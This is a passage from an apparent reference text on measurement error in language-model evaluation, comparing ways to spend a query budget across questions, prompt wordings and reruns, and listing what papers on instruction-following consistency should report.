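Messing simulated three ways of spending the same budget to estimate a model's accuracy, using 200 MMLU questions. The "naive" strategy used one prompt and ran each question three times, so two-thirds of its calls were reruns. The "standard" strategy used one prompt and one run, which left more calls for new questions. The third strategy used a D-study to choose the numbers of questions, prompts and runs. It added new questions until it had used all 200, then added new prompt variants. This strategy's error was about half that of the standard strategy at the same nominal budget. Its 95% intervals contained the correct value at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the other two.

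Two features of the comparison may help explain the halving. The standard strategy uses one prompt and one run, so it can't use more than 200 calls, and at larger budgets the comparison is between a small study and a bigger one. Every MMLU question also used the same prompt template, so a template that suited the model would raise its score on all of them. Like a context effect, this doesn't shrink as questions are added. If it dominates the remaining error, averaging over five prompts would cut the error to 1/√5, or 45%, of its size with one prompt (calculated for this reference), which would explain the result. In a benchmark where each instruction has its own paraphrases, much of the wording effect already averages out across instructions, so extra paraphrases should help less.

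Wang's advice is for a different task, comparing two models on a fixed set of questions. Giving both models the same questions cancels the effect of question difficulty that they share, so sampling makes up more of the remaining noise. The figures below, calculated for this reference from the April 2026 version of Messing's MMLU components, show how much this changes the value of reruns. They leave out effects that a prompt has on all questions alike.

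| Change to the study | Error in one model's accuracy | Error in the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs of each question instead of one | 7% lower | 18% lower |
| Three times as many questions | 42% lower | 42% lower |

Reruns are more than twice as useful for the comparison. New questions are better in both cases, but often none are available. For example, a researcher who has used all of HumanEval's problems can only reword or rerun them.

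Averaging several answers per question helps most when the two models are very similar. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth as large as the noise from sampling. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer.

A researcher with a fixed set of instructions can combine the two recommendations by repeating each instruction in a new wording each time. Both models should get the same wordings, so that the effect of a wording that is hard for both cancels out. The square-root formula then uses σ²(mw:i), the extent to which a wording helps one model more than the other, in place of σ²(w:i).

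### What a paper should report

Few papers report enough for readers to do these calculations. Anand examined 227 papers that compared AI systems using a judge model. About 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of items, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, and about 20% reported whether the evaluation had been repeated. Two language models coded the papers, and their coding agreed reasonably well with that of human coders.

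The missing information can change how readers should interpret a result. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points, larger than any of the 17 improvements. Some of them may be real, but a single evaluation of that size could not distinguish them from noise. The threshold comes from Anand's rubric and judges, so it is only approximate for the original studies.

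A paper on how consistently models follow instructions should report at least the following:

- The exact text of every instruction, paraphrase and context, with an account of who wrote them and whether the researchers dropped any after seeing results.
- The model version, the dates of testing, the temperature and other settings, and whether any service stored responses.
- The number of runs of each prompt, and the value of k for any score that requires k responses to pass.
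- The scorer and its version, with its error rate in each condition and, for a judge model, how often it changes its verdict on the same response.
- The average pass rate, with a standard error and a statement of which facets that error covers.
- How often verdicts differ between runs of the same prompt, between paraphrases and between contexts.
- The variance components with their intervals, the scale (probability or log-odds), and which facets the analysis treats as fixed.

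Researchers should also say how many configurations they tried. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tested ten configurations and published the best one gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale without any improvement in the model. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cut this advantage by 46%.

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per response, listing the model, instruction, paraphrase, context, run, date, scorer and verdict. The table is small even for 18,000 responses, and other researchers can use it to choose a different object of measurement or treat a different facet as fixed without querying the models again.
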